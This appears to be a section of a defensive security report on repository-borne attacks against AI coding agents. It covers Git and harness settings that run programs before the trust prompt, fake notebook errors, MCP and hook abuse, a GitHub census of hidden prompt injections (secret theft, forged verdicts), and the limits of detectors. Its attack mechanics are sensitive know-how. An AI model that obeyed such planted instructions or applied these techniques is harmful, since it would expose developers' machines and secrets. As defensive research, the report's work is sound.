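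Data scientists use Jupyter notebooks to combine code with explanations and charts. A notebook is a structured text file that stores each piece of code with its last output. GitHub displays this saved output without running the code. Anyone can edit the file to change the output, so it may not be what the code produced. A stranger can therefore add a fake error message that recommends a harmful command, and both the user and the agent may take it for a real one.

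An error message saved in a notebook looks like the live replies that models usually obeyed in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. But a model would read the saved message from a file, so those results don't show how often models would obey it. Rerunning the notebook in a disposable environment would show whether the code produces the message. Clearing the saved outputs removes the message without changing the code.

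Saved notebook outputs can also contain images and formatted web content, which has the same hiding places as a README. The file stores each image as a long string of letters and digits, which an agent reading the raw file is unlikely to understand. A harness with its own notebook reader may decode the string and pass the picture to the model, which can then read any words in it. An auditor who looks only for image files in the repository would miss that picture.

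## Configuration files that run programs

Many execution payloads are project settings that name a program for the harness, the editor or Git to start. A team may share such a setting to check for missing packages at the start of every session, or to give the agent a database tool, so that each developer does not have to set this up alone. An attacker can use the same setting to name their own program, which normally runs with the user's privileges and may finish before the model receives any text.

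### Files that can start a program

The table lists the main files. Project trust is the user's approval, usually given once per folder, for a harness or editor to load a project's own settings.

| File in the project | What reads it | When a program can start | What the user approves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.git/config` | Git | When anything runs certain Git commands in the folder | Nothing, if a harness runs Git before its trust prompt |
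| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Visual Studio Code | When the folder opens, if a task has that setting | Project trust |
| `.claude/settings.json` (hooks) | Claude Code | At a set moment, such as the start of a session | Project trust |
| `.claude/settings.json` (environment) | Claude Code and the programs it starts | When a program that uses the value next runs | Project trust |
| `.mcp.json` | Claude Code | At the start of a session | Project trust and a separate prompt, which some sessions skip |
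| `.codex/config.toml` (MCP servers) | Codex | When the project opens | Project trust |
| Hooks in `.codex/` | Codex | At a set moment | Project trust, then the definition of each hook |
| `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json` | Editors that support development containers | When the editor builds or starts the container | The use of the container |

A task is a stored command, such as one that builds the project. A hook is a command that a harness or Git runs automatically when a particular event occurs. An MCP server can run remotely, but a local one is a process that the harness starts on the user's computer.

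Environment variables are named values that one program passes to the programs it starts. Most are harmless, but some determine which code runs. `PATH`, for example, lists the folders the computer searches when a command gives only a program's name.

A development container is an isolated environment that an editor builds from a description in the project, so that everyone works with the same tools. All of its setup commands run inside the container except `initializeCommand`, which runs on the user's machine before the container exists.

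No such table can be complete. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) adds programming language startup files and ordinary executables, and inline commands in skills belong in the table too. Any program can give its own meaning to an environment variable, so Datadog expects every list of dangerous variable names to miss some.

### From opening the folder to the first prompt

Suppose a recruiter sends a developer a project as a take-home test, and the developer starts a coding agent in its folder. Harnesses differ in the details, but the usual order is:

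1. The harness runs Git in the background to find out which branch the project is on and which files have changed.
2. The harness asks whether the user trusts the folder.
3. If the user says yes, the harness loads the project's settings, starts its MCP servers and runs any hooks for the start of a session. It may also run Git again.
4. The user types the first request, and the model receives it.

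A trust prompt controls only what the harness does after the user answers. If Git starts an attacker's program in step 1, the program has already run by the time the developer chooses "no". The harness's makers have to move the Git commands after the prompt or run them with the dangerous settings switched off, because clearer wording in the prompt can't fix this.

Claude Code also saves the user's answer about whether to trust a directory, according to Anthropic's documentation, so an update can add a new setting to a folder the user already trusts.

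On a continuous integration server, no user is present to answer a trust dialog. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes tests by the security company Adversa AI, in which Claude Code ran on such a server through Anthropic's official GitHub Action. The dialog never appeared, and a project file from an outsider's pull request could start a helper program with access to the server's credentials. Unlike the pull request attacks by Isbarov and colleagues, this attack doesn't need a model to follow an instruction file.

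### How a status check starts a program

Git normally finds changed files by checking every file in the project, which is slow if there are many. The setting `core.fsmonitor` can name a helper program that reports the changes instead. Git runs the helper whenever it refreshes its record of the files, including for `git status` and `git diff`. Git reads the setting from the project's own `.git/config` and doesn't check what the helper does, so an attacker can put any command there. The value `true` is harmless because it only switches on Git's built-in monitor.

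Researchers have used other Git settings in the same way:

| Setting | Ordinary purpose | Harness in which researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| `core.fsmonitor` | Finding changed files faster | Claude Code, Codex, goose and others |
| `core.hooksPath` | Keeping Git's hooks in a chosen folder | Codex Desktop |
| `attr.tree` with a clean or process filter | Converting files as Git handles them | Codex Desktop |
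| `log.showSignature` with `gpg.program` | Checking signatures on past changes | Claude Code |

OpenAI published entries for the three Codex flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on 1 September 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers `core.fsmonitor`, *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers `core.hooksPath`, and *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers the filters. OpenAI says that in each case the attacker's program ran without the user's approval and outside Codex's command sandbox, which normally limits what the agent's commands can reach.

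OpenAI fixed the first flaw in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program. The desktop program had all three flaws, and OpenAI fixed them in version 26.519.22136 on macOS and version 26.519.21041 on Windows.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which of the three flaws is worst. The filter flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 and the other two score 7.3, although all three require the user to open a prepared folder. The higher score is based on an attack that needs no user action, but Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026), a notice from the organisers of the Pwn2Own hacking contest, where the flaw came to light, states that the target must open a malicious folder.

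### GitSpawn

On the same day, Francisco Rosales of the security company Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight such flaws in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports which versions Manifold tested and when the attacker's command ran:

| Harness | When the command ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
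|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `claude ultrareview` | When the user ran that command | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user signed in | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Open in 1.0.13 |
| goose | When the user ran `goose review`, before any contact with a model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
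| Codex | While it collected information about the repository | Fixed in 0.131.0 |

Cursor has also shipped a fix. The vendors behind the four open entries may have shipped fixes since Manifold's retest, so it is worth checking the current release notes. Manifold said it had also found the same pattern in agents it did not name.

The vulnerable step can be an ordinary one, as it was in goose, which ran `git diff` in the project to list the changes for its review. Debian's *CVE-2026-72718* explains that goose didn't remove the attacker's Git settings first, and that its permission system covered the model's tool calls but not this background command. Even a user who had set goose to ask before every action would not have been asked before the command ran.

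According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates of other people's earlier reports. Attackers could presumably have found the flaws just as easily, since the method needs only a list of the Git commands that a harness runs at startup.

### A flaw that returned

Microsoft and JetBrains had fixed the same problem in their code editors years earlier. Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 and JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1 ran `git status` in a project before the user decided whether to trust it.

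*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Nizry found the problem in Claude Code for the security company Sonar. Anthropic removed the early `git status` in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, including one that listed past changes. Several settings Nizry tried failed because Claude Code captures Git's output in a way that never starts some helper programs. He then found that a project could turn on signature checks and name its own program to perform them.

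He also found two routes through `.claude/settings.json`: a setting for a script that supplies the user's access key, which Claude Code ran at startup, and a hook that could run before the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed all of these in version 2.0.71, in December 2025. Manifold then found the early `core.fsmonitor` behaviour in version 2.1.193, from 25 June 2026.

Removing one command at a time therefore protected Claude Code only as long as nobody added another. Nizry recommends running nothing that can execute a project's commands until the user has approved the folder, which is safer than judging each Git command separately. A toolmaker that needs to run Git before approval can blank out the dangerous settings, as Manifold advises for `core.fsmonitor`. This works only for the settings the toolmaker knows to blank out, and OpenAI's three records each concern a different setting.

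Other flaws involved the trust check. Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used a small Git file to decide whether a folder belonged to a project the user already trusted, but didn't verify the file's contents. According to the vulnerability tracker Intruder, a cloned repository could name a trusted folder in that file, skip the trust dialog and run its hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess a folder the user trusted. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

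Similarly, Codex 0.23.0 and earlier loaded a project's MCP configuration without confirmation, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026). An entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID covers a Codex setting that names a program to notify the user when the agent finishes a turn. A project could supply that program too. *Takedown* (2025), a broader survey, found 15 security issues in eight coding agents.

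### Why a copied folder differs from a clone

A project's `.git` folder contains its history, Git hooks and local configuration. When someone clones the project, Git downloads the history and files but not the sender's hooks or configuration, and it writes a new `.git/config` on the receiving machine. An attacker can't include them in the project's files either, because Git does not allow a folder named `.git` to be stored as part of a project.

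Copying the folder itself copies everything in it, including `.git`. Manifold, quoted in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, names shared ZIP archives, shared drives, sync folders and USB sticks as possible routes. The ZIP file that GitHub offers for download, however, leaves out `.git` because GitHub builds it from the project's files.

This requirement rules out the easiest attack, publishing a malicious project on GitHub and waiting for people to clone it, but an attacker can still target specific people. Colleagues and consultants often exchange projects as archives, and a recruiter can plausibly send one. A recipient who doesn't need the history can delete the `.git` folder before starting any agent or editor.

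A *bare repository* keeps Git's data in a normal folder instead of one named `.git`, so an attacker can store one inside another project, and cloning that project copies it along with its configuration. A Git command run inside that folder may then apply the attacker's settings. Git's `safe.bareRepository` setting, available since 2022, can stop Git from using such repositories automatically.

The security company grith placed a hostile line in a delivered `.git/config` and ran `git status` with Git 2.43.0 in three ways:

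| How grith ran Git | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal settings | The payload ran |
| With the `safe.bareRepository` protection | The payload ran |
| With `core.fsmonitor` blanked | Git did not run the payload |

The protection failed because a received folder with its own `.git` is an ordinary repository, not a bare one. grith sells a product that confines agents, but anyone can repeat this test with a harmless command.

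*Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* describes its author's initial view that such attacks were not Git's fault, because settings such as `core.fsmonitor` are legitimate features and the vulnerable program is whichever one runs Git in an unchecked folder. The author had the impression that Git's security team agreed. This view makes the developers of every harness and editor responsible for preventing the attacks, and the GitSpawn results suggest that many of them had not done so.

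### Cursor and ordinary clones

An attacker could exploit two flaws in Cursor through an ordinary clone, without any special Git configuration. In one, the project supplied setup commands for a *worktree*, a separate working copy that lets an agent make changes without touching the user's own files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor's command-line agent ran these commands before asking whether the user trusted the project. The commands also ran outside the sandbox, even when the user had explicitly turned it on.

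Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. Cursor shipped a fix for the early execution three days later, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. Users who install updates only for announced security problems would have had no reason to install this one.

The other flaw affected Cursor on Windows. When a project opened, Cursor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project itself. If the repository had a file named `git.exe` in its top folder, Cursor could run that file instead of the real Git. Mindgard, another security company, reported the flaw in December 2025 and published the details seven months later. Cursor still had no patch at that point, according to The Hacker News (2026).

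Mindgard's founder thought the most likely cause was that Cursor tried to run "git" without specifying its location, and Windows included the project folder in its search for the program. An auditor can find this payload by its filename alone, since a source repository has almost no reason to contain a copy of Git.

### What Datadog ran after trust

Most of the attacks above bypass the trust prompt. Datadog tested what a malicious project could do after the user had accepted the prompt, and published its tests on 3 August 2026. Its researchers assumed that reviewers would look for hooks, so they tried to run code at startup without declaring any hooks.

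Codex became stricter about hooks in three steps. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading them from projects the user had not trusted. Version 0.129.0 began hashing the exact definition of each command hook and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt.

The review covers a hook's definition, which may only point to a file. Suppose a user approves a hook that runs `scripts/check.sh`. If a later update changes the script but not the definition, the definition's hash stays the same and the approval still applies. Anyone reviewing a hook therefore has to read the script too, and reread it after updates.

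Datadog found that MCP servers had no such second review. A project's `.codex/config.toml` can define a local server by naming a program and its arguments, and Codex started that program as soon as the trusted project opened, even if the model never called the server. An attacker could therefore avoid the hook review by defining the same command as a server.

In the Claude Code test, the project's settings file changed the `PATH` environment variable so that a folder inside the repository came first. That folder contained a script named `git`. When Claude Code next ran Git to gather information about the project, the script ran instead of the real program. It recorded that it had run and then passed the command on to Git, so Claude Code continued normally and the user saw nothing unusual.

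The settings file in this test contained only a list of folders, most of them standard, so an auditor would have had to look in the unfamiliar one to find the script. Datadog mentions similar variables for Bash, JavaScript and Python, which take effect later, when the agent or the user first runs a program that reads them.

Neither test needed a response from the model or an approval for a shell command. Datadog, which sells a product that monitors coding agents, reports demonstrations instead of success rates. The lack of success rates matters less here than it did for prompt injection, because a setting starts its program every time, while a model follows an instruction only some of the time. The results can still go out of date if the makers of Codex or Claude Code change how these settings work.

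### Contagious Interview and the npm hooks

Criminals already use project settings this way. Datadog cites Microsoft's account of the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone a malicious project and trust it in Visual Studio Code. The editor then ran a task from the project. Running such tasks is an ordinary editor feature, so the attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw. They didn't need a coding agent either, but an agent with the same kind of setting gives attackers another way to run their code.

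A job interview is a good setting for the trick because the applicant has a reason to open a stranger's code, little time, and some reluctance to question a possible employer. The advice to open only trusted projects is hard to follow when refusing may mean not getting the job.

In the second incident, three malicious packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, installed session-start hooks for Claude Code that ran each time someone reopened an affected project. A developer could therefore have cloned a clean repository, audited it properly, and acquired the hook later with a dependency. The developer might already have trusted the folder by then, and Datadog notes that Claude Code has no hook review like Codex's.

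The hooks also let the attacker run code again after installation. Because a hook sits in a settings file, it may remain after the package is deleted. Someone who discovers a malicious package should check the project's agent settings as well as its dependencies. Datadog mentions both incidents only briefly and doesn't say how many developers they affected.

### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

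Adversa's tests, which the company calls TrustFall, led to a dispute over what the trust prompt means. A malicious project needed two small files. One defined an MCP server with an ordinary name such as "linter" (a tool that checks code style), and the other told the harness to approve that server automatically. The server started once the user accepted the folder. Adversa examined Claude Code 2.1.129 most closely and found the same behaviour in Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

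Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, according to Utevsky, who led the research. In Anthropic's view, a user who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's full configuration, so the prompt is working as designed regardless of what runs afterwards.

Good arguments support this position. A project's build scripts and tests are programs too, and a developer who trusts the project will probably run them within minutes. Asking about every setting separately would add to the prompts that users already approve without reading. The harness also can't judge whether a team's database tool is malicious, so the decision falls to the user, who knows more about where the project came from.

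But many users read the "trust this folder" prompt as permission for the agent to read the files. Help Net Security points out that developers have long cloned unfamiliar projects to inspect them before running anything. A person who asks an agent to explain a project is doing the same. They haven't decided to run the project's code, and may be using the agent to help decide.

The prompts do little to correct this impression. All four defaulted to trust when Adversa tested them. Gemini CLI listed the helper programs by name, so a careful user could check them. Cursor's agent mentioned MCP only in general terms, and Copilot CLI did not mention it. Claude Code asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP disabled, but Anthropic removed that option.

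An older advisory supports the users' side. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* covers a version with the prompt "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The advisory classes the prompt as a vulnerability because the wording didn't properly explain that answering "yes" let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. If an unclear prompt can be a security flaw, consent depends on what users had reason to understand as well as what they clicked.

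The reply is based on developers' habits and the wording of the prompts, not on a survey of what users believed, but it is still the safer assumption for anyone designing a prompt. A harness could let users trust a folder for reading only, with hooks, servers and environment settings off until they ask for them. This would suit developers who only want to look at the code as well as those ready to work on it.

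Until prompts offer that choice, Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. A user who wouldn't run the script on their own machine should answer "no" and read the files in a plain text viewer, or open the project in a disposable environment. Anthropic's argument applies only to what happens after the user answers the prompt. In the affected versions of Claude Code and Hermes Agent, Git started the attacker's command before the user had consented to anything.

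## How common hidden payloads are, and why they are hard to detect

Most of the attacks described so far are researchers' demonstrations, so they show what can work but not how often anyone tries it. The best evidence on frequency is Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub, completed in November 2026. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display and that is addressed to an AI agent, and found about 16 cases per million issues, pull requests and comments. About one in fifty of those was an attack.

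### How the census worked

Two thirds of the material, about 95 million items, came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026. Another 47.6 million items came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the data back to August 2025 and added comments. The researchers also downloaded the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

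The simplest way to look for hidden payloads is to search for suspicious phrases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of the open web, searched for 3,963 phrases because running a classifier on 1.2 billion pages would have taken too much computing power. Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of 3,721 phrases on one month of GitHub activity. After they discarded text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Of these, 53 were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch such attacks. Programmers often discuss prompt injection on GitHub, so a search for its vocabulary finds many of those discussions. It also misses attacks that use other words or languages.

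The researchers therefore searched for hiding places instead of phrases. Their program extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments, then dropped the routine markers that automated tools leave. In READMEs, it also looked for invisible Unicode, white LaTeX and CSS hiding. This step uses no language model, and one laptop-class machine can process about 4,300 items per second.

Most hidden text has nothing to do with agents, so two language models filtered it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, screened every item with instructions to flag anything doubtful, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra rechecked what Luna had flagged. A program then discarded items whose hidden text came entirely from a project's issue or pull request template, and people reviewed everything that remained.

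| What happened to the issues, pull requests and comments | Number |
|---|---|
| The program scanned them | 142,716,078 |
| The program found hidden text in them | 4,902,477 |
| Luna flagged them | 34,448 |
| Terra kept them | 13,141 |
| They contained more than template text | 5,251 |
| Reviewers confirmed that the hidden text was for AI | 2,281 |
| Reviewers classed the hidden text as an attack | 43 |

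The template check removed 60% of the items that Terra had kept. Without it, one line in a project's template asking agents to identify themselves would have counted once for every pull request, attributed to whoever opened it.

The reviewers also excluded owners testing their own agents, and harmless probes by outsiders that were openly identified as tests. They kept probes that sent data to an outside collection service, since such a service can receive real secrets. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 of the items, including all 43 attacks, and the reviewers settled disagreements by discussion. Nakibly and Babo don't report how often the two reviewers agreed before discussion, so it is hard to tell how much the categories depend on who applied them.

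### What the hidden text was for

The 2,281 findings came from 435 repositories and fell into four groups:

| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | One agent posts a hidden claim so that other agents leave an issue alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A pull request asks GitHub's Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A template tells agents not to edit the section meant for a person |
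| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | A forged note tells an issue-sorting agent to let an issue through |

The overall rate more than doubled during the crawl, from 7.0 findings per million new items in June to 15.4 in September. Coordination between a project's own agents caused most of the increase. The number of attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June and 4 in September.

The coordination messages could become a security problem because they are plain text in public threads, where anyone who can comment can post an identical one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They found no attacker copying a project's real markers, and they didn't test whether the projects' agents check who wrote a marker.

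Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets that the agent could reach, 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, and 8 tried to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request. Nearly all the attacks were in issues. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration first.

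The 43 attacks came from fewer than 43 attackers. One account filed eleven of them, all on one day and in its own repositories. Each contained an instruction for any agent that took on the issue to star the account's other projects before fixing the bug. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove an exploit works, so some of these may have been unannounced tests. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Closing an issue does not remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

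Hidden text for agents appeared in the READMEs of 107 of the two million repositories. The text steered what agents write in 80 repositories, restricted agents in 23 and attacked them in 4. The four attacks use only two payloads, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. HTML comments hid the text in 105 repositories, CSS in one and invisible Unicode in another.

Popular projects may not be typical, so Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week in October 2026. They found no attacks and concluded that attackers don't operate in obscure new repositories, but the sample is too small to support this. At the rate in popular READMEs, two per million, a sample this size would contain 0.5 attacks on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The result is consistent with any rate up to about 12 per million, six times the rate in popular projects.

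### Whether the attacks would have worked

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on the five models, setting up each model as the type of agent the attack targeted, such as one that sorts issues or reviews code. They ran every attack twice, with and without its HTML comments, and counted an action as a success only if the model took it with the comments and not without them.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, followed 8 of the 43 attacks, one of them only in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and three current Claude models followed none. Luna also followed none once the comments were removed.

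Seven of Luna's eight failures were on attacks against issue-sorting agents. Projects have good reason to use a small, cheap model for that job, since the agent runs on every new issue. Luna followed 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict but only 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. This may be because applying a label is part of the agent's normal work, while sending out an access token is not.

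Luna also screened the hidden text in the census, where the researchers marked it as data and told the model never to follow it. A detector built on a language model reads the attacker's words just as the agent does, so its designers have to protect it against the same attacks.

Of the stronger models, Claude Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of the 43 runs with comments, and Claude Opus in 22. Returning no answer blocks the attack but leaves the issue unsorted, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a project.

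The zeros are also uncertain, since no successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% for attacks like these.

### What the census did not count

The census covers only hidden text in READMEs, issues, pull requests and comments, so it leaves out visible text, source code, commit messages, instruction files, images and settings files. Its figures would be the same even if the disguised setup steps, poisoned rule files and hostile Git configurations described earlier were all common.

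Even for hidden text, the count is a minimum. The program extracted only HTML comments from text outside READMEs. Reviewers checked only items that both models had kept, so they could not recover an attack that either model wrongly dismissed. Comments and reviews came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held roughly 2% as many issues as the crawl found.

One in 3.3 million is therefore the rate of confirmed attacks in the HTML comments of issues, pull requests and discussion threads. It isn't the probability that a cloned repository is malicious, since a clone doesn't include issues. The README figure is more useful to a visitor, but it covers only one file per repository.

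Nakibly and Babo point out that their 16 findings per million items are similar to the open web's 13 injections per million pages. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the web study matched phrases while their census looked for hidden text, and the two methods behaved differently in their own trial.

### Three separate detection problems

A tool that looks for payloads has to know every channel through which content can reach the agent, recover what the agent will receive through each one, and judge whether that content is harmful. Programs are much better at some of this than at the rest:

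| Problem | What a program can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every channel | Check every known file name, format and setting | Show that the list is complete |
| Recovering what the agent receives | Extract, decode and convert content by fixed rules | Recover content that arrives only when the project runs |
| Judging intent | Rank passages for a person to read | Decide reliably who would be harmed |

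A channel is any route by which a repository's content can reach the model or start a program. A scanner can't find a payload in a channel it doesn't check, which is why CodeRabbit missed the Ghostcommit picture. The list of channels also changes with the harness. For example, a list written for Claude Code in August would not have included `AGENTS.md`. A program can check thousands of files against a list, but someone has to keep the list up to date for each harness.

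Recovery is the easiest of these problems to automate. Extracting HTML comments, turning tag characters back into letters and shrinking an image with the harness's own code all follow fixed rules, so a correct program always gives the right result. The difficulty is knowing which rules apply. For example, the text that the model receives from a `CLAUDE.md` depends on whether Claude Code loads the file or the model opens it, so a scanner has to keep both versions. A scanner also can't recover text that isn't in the repository, such as the command that 0DIN's demonstration fetched from a DNS entry.

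Judging intent is the hardest part of detection to automate, because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it and whose agent reads it.

In the census, a capable model, Terra, often got this wrong. Of the 5,251 items that reached human review, Terra had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. Of the rest, 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, whose commanding tone resembles an attack, and most of the others weren't meant for agents. Terra had also put 11 of the 43 real attacks in the milder category of text that steers what an agent writes. In the README scan, 94% of the repositories that a different model flagged contained nothing aimed at agents.

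Terra received only an item's title, its hidden text and a few facts such as the repository's name. The reviewers could also read the visible text, the project's code and the history of the discussion. A model with that information too would probably make fewer mistakes. People can also miss attacks. None of the reviewers in the ReadSecBench study identified one when their task was to improve the writing.

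### Detectors on code and documentation

Several companies and research groups offer small classifiers that score a text for prompt injection. They need little enough compute to run on every file, but their published results are poor predictors of how well they will work on a repository.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors by setting each to flag 1% of the harmless texts in a test and measuring how many attacks it caught. PIGuard had the highest score on BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions, where it caught 95.1% of them. It caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, where the attacks are in the output of an agent's tools. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 BIPIA texts, so its BIPIA score mostly measured how well it recognised familiar material. Liu notes that Mozilla.ai had used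 BIPIA's email and table tasks in a November 2025 comparison and concluded from them that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of that benchmark's attacks but only 37.7% of BIPIA's. Detectors also differed in the kinds of attack they caught. Sheltron, another small classifier, caught 87% of BIPIA's attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16% of one group of attacks on code. A general language model that Liu asked to judge the same texts caught 61% of those code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change the answer. A team that chose either detector by its average score could miss most attacks of one type.

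Liu also ran the detectors on about 2,500 harmless passages from GitHub READMEs. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of them at its default setting. The passages it flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and the rate fell to 5.6% when Liu removed this markup. Removing the markup also lowered the rate for ProtectAI's second detector, from 9.8% to 4.2%. Liu left two other detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every README passage.

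Stripping markup is an easy way to reduce a scanner's false alarms, but it can also discard HTML comments, which held nearly all the hidden text for agents in the census. Extracting the comments first and checking them separately from the visible text would be better.

Harmless text about security also causes false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that was almost perfect on test data resembling its training data, but it flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Another of their detectors caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in prompts about code. They tested the detectors on prompts that people might type to a chatbot, not on repository files, so the rates may not carry over. However, the false alarms resemble those in the census's keyword trial, and a project that makes security tools would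 probably trigger many.

Adjusting a detector's threshold often doesn't help. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI's second detector missed more than 98% of indirect injections when limited to flagging 1% of harmless documents, even with a threshold chosen for each test. It scored many harmless documents as high as the attacks, so no threshold could separate them.

Tools for particular kinds of file can do better. SkillGate checks skill files before an agent installs them. It searches each file for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 1,650 files, 9.1% of them malicious. It caught 76.9% of the malicious files and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, compared with 17.4% and 50.4% for two existing scanners. The researchers built the tool themselves and assumed that attackers don't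 know it is in use. By default, a file that matches no pattern passes without the model reading it, so a disguised instruction in ordinary English might get through.

More context can remove many false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 agent skills and compared the verdicts of several scanners. The share of skills that failed ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Five scanners all checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one of them flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

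For 2,887 flagged cases, the researchers then had a model compare the skill with the rest of its repository. Only 15 still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that reads cloud credentials is alarming by itself but normal in a project for managing cloud servers. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. This supports the result, but the sample is small.

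This method works less well against a malicious owner, because the owner also writes the README and the code that the model uses as context. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could make a whole repository look consistent. The context is more useful when the attacker controls only one part of a project, as with an outsider's pull request.

Poisoned rule files are particularly hard to detect. Wang and colleagues found that five detectors either missed many poisoned files or flagged many harmless ones. The Ghostcommit group's detector did much better, but on attacks the group had chosen itself. Maloyan and Namiot report in their survey that attackers who can test their text against a defence and revise it defeat many published defences.

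### How rarity affects an alarm

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare enough. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, which is far better than any of the measured detectors above. In the census, there was one attack per 3.3 million items. For each attack, the scanner would therefore raise about

3,300,000 × 0.001 = 3,300 false alarms.

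At one minute per alarm, someone would spend 55 hours reading for every attack.

Now suppose that 1 item in 100 is malicious. The scanner catches 99 of the 100 attacks among 10,000 items. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,900 harmless items, or about 10, so 99 of the 109 alarms (91%) are correct. The scanner is the same in both cases, and only the share of malicious items (the base rate) has changed.

A short formula covers both cases. If *s* is the share of attacks that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless items that it flags, then

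odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × *s* / *f*.

For this scanner, *s* / *f* is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. An alarm turns odds of 1 to 3.3 million into about 1 to 3,300, and odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 1. The table applies the formula to some of the measured results:

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | Chance that an alarm is right if 1 item in 3.3 million is an attack | The same if 1 item in 100 is an attack |
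|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary scanner | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 | 91% |
| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo | 82.2% | 1% | 1 in 40,000 | 45% |
| SkillGate on skill files | 76.9% | 1.13% | 1 in 48,000 | 41% |
| PIGuard on AgentDojo | 2.1% | 1% | 1 in 1.6 million | 2% |

The last two columns assume that a detector performs as well on new material as it did in its test. Liu's results give good reason to doubt this, but the columns still show how much a test set can overstate how reliable a detector's alarms are. Nearly one in ten of SkillGate's test files was malicious, and 87% of its alarms on those files were right. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their best detector. If 1 prompt in 10 is an attack, 89% of its alarms are right, but if 1 in 1,000 is, only 7% are.

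#### Scanning millions of items

The census shows that when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is very low. After the template check, Terra's attack label was wrong for 987 of 142.7 million items, or about 7 per million. That rate is more than a hundred times lower than the imaginary scanner's, but 97% of Terra's attack labels were still wrong.

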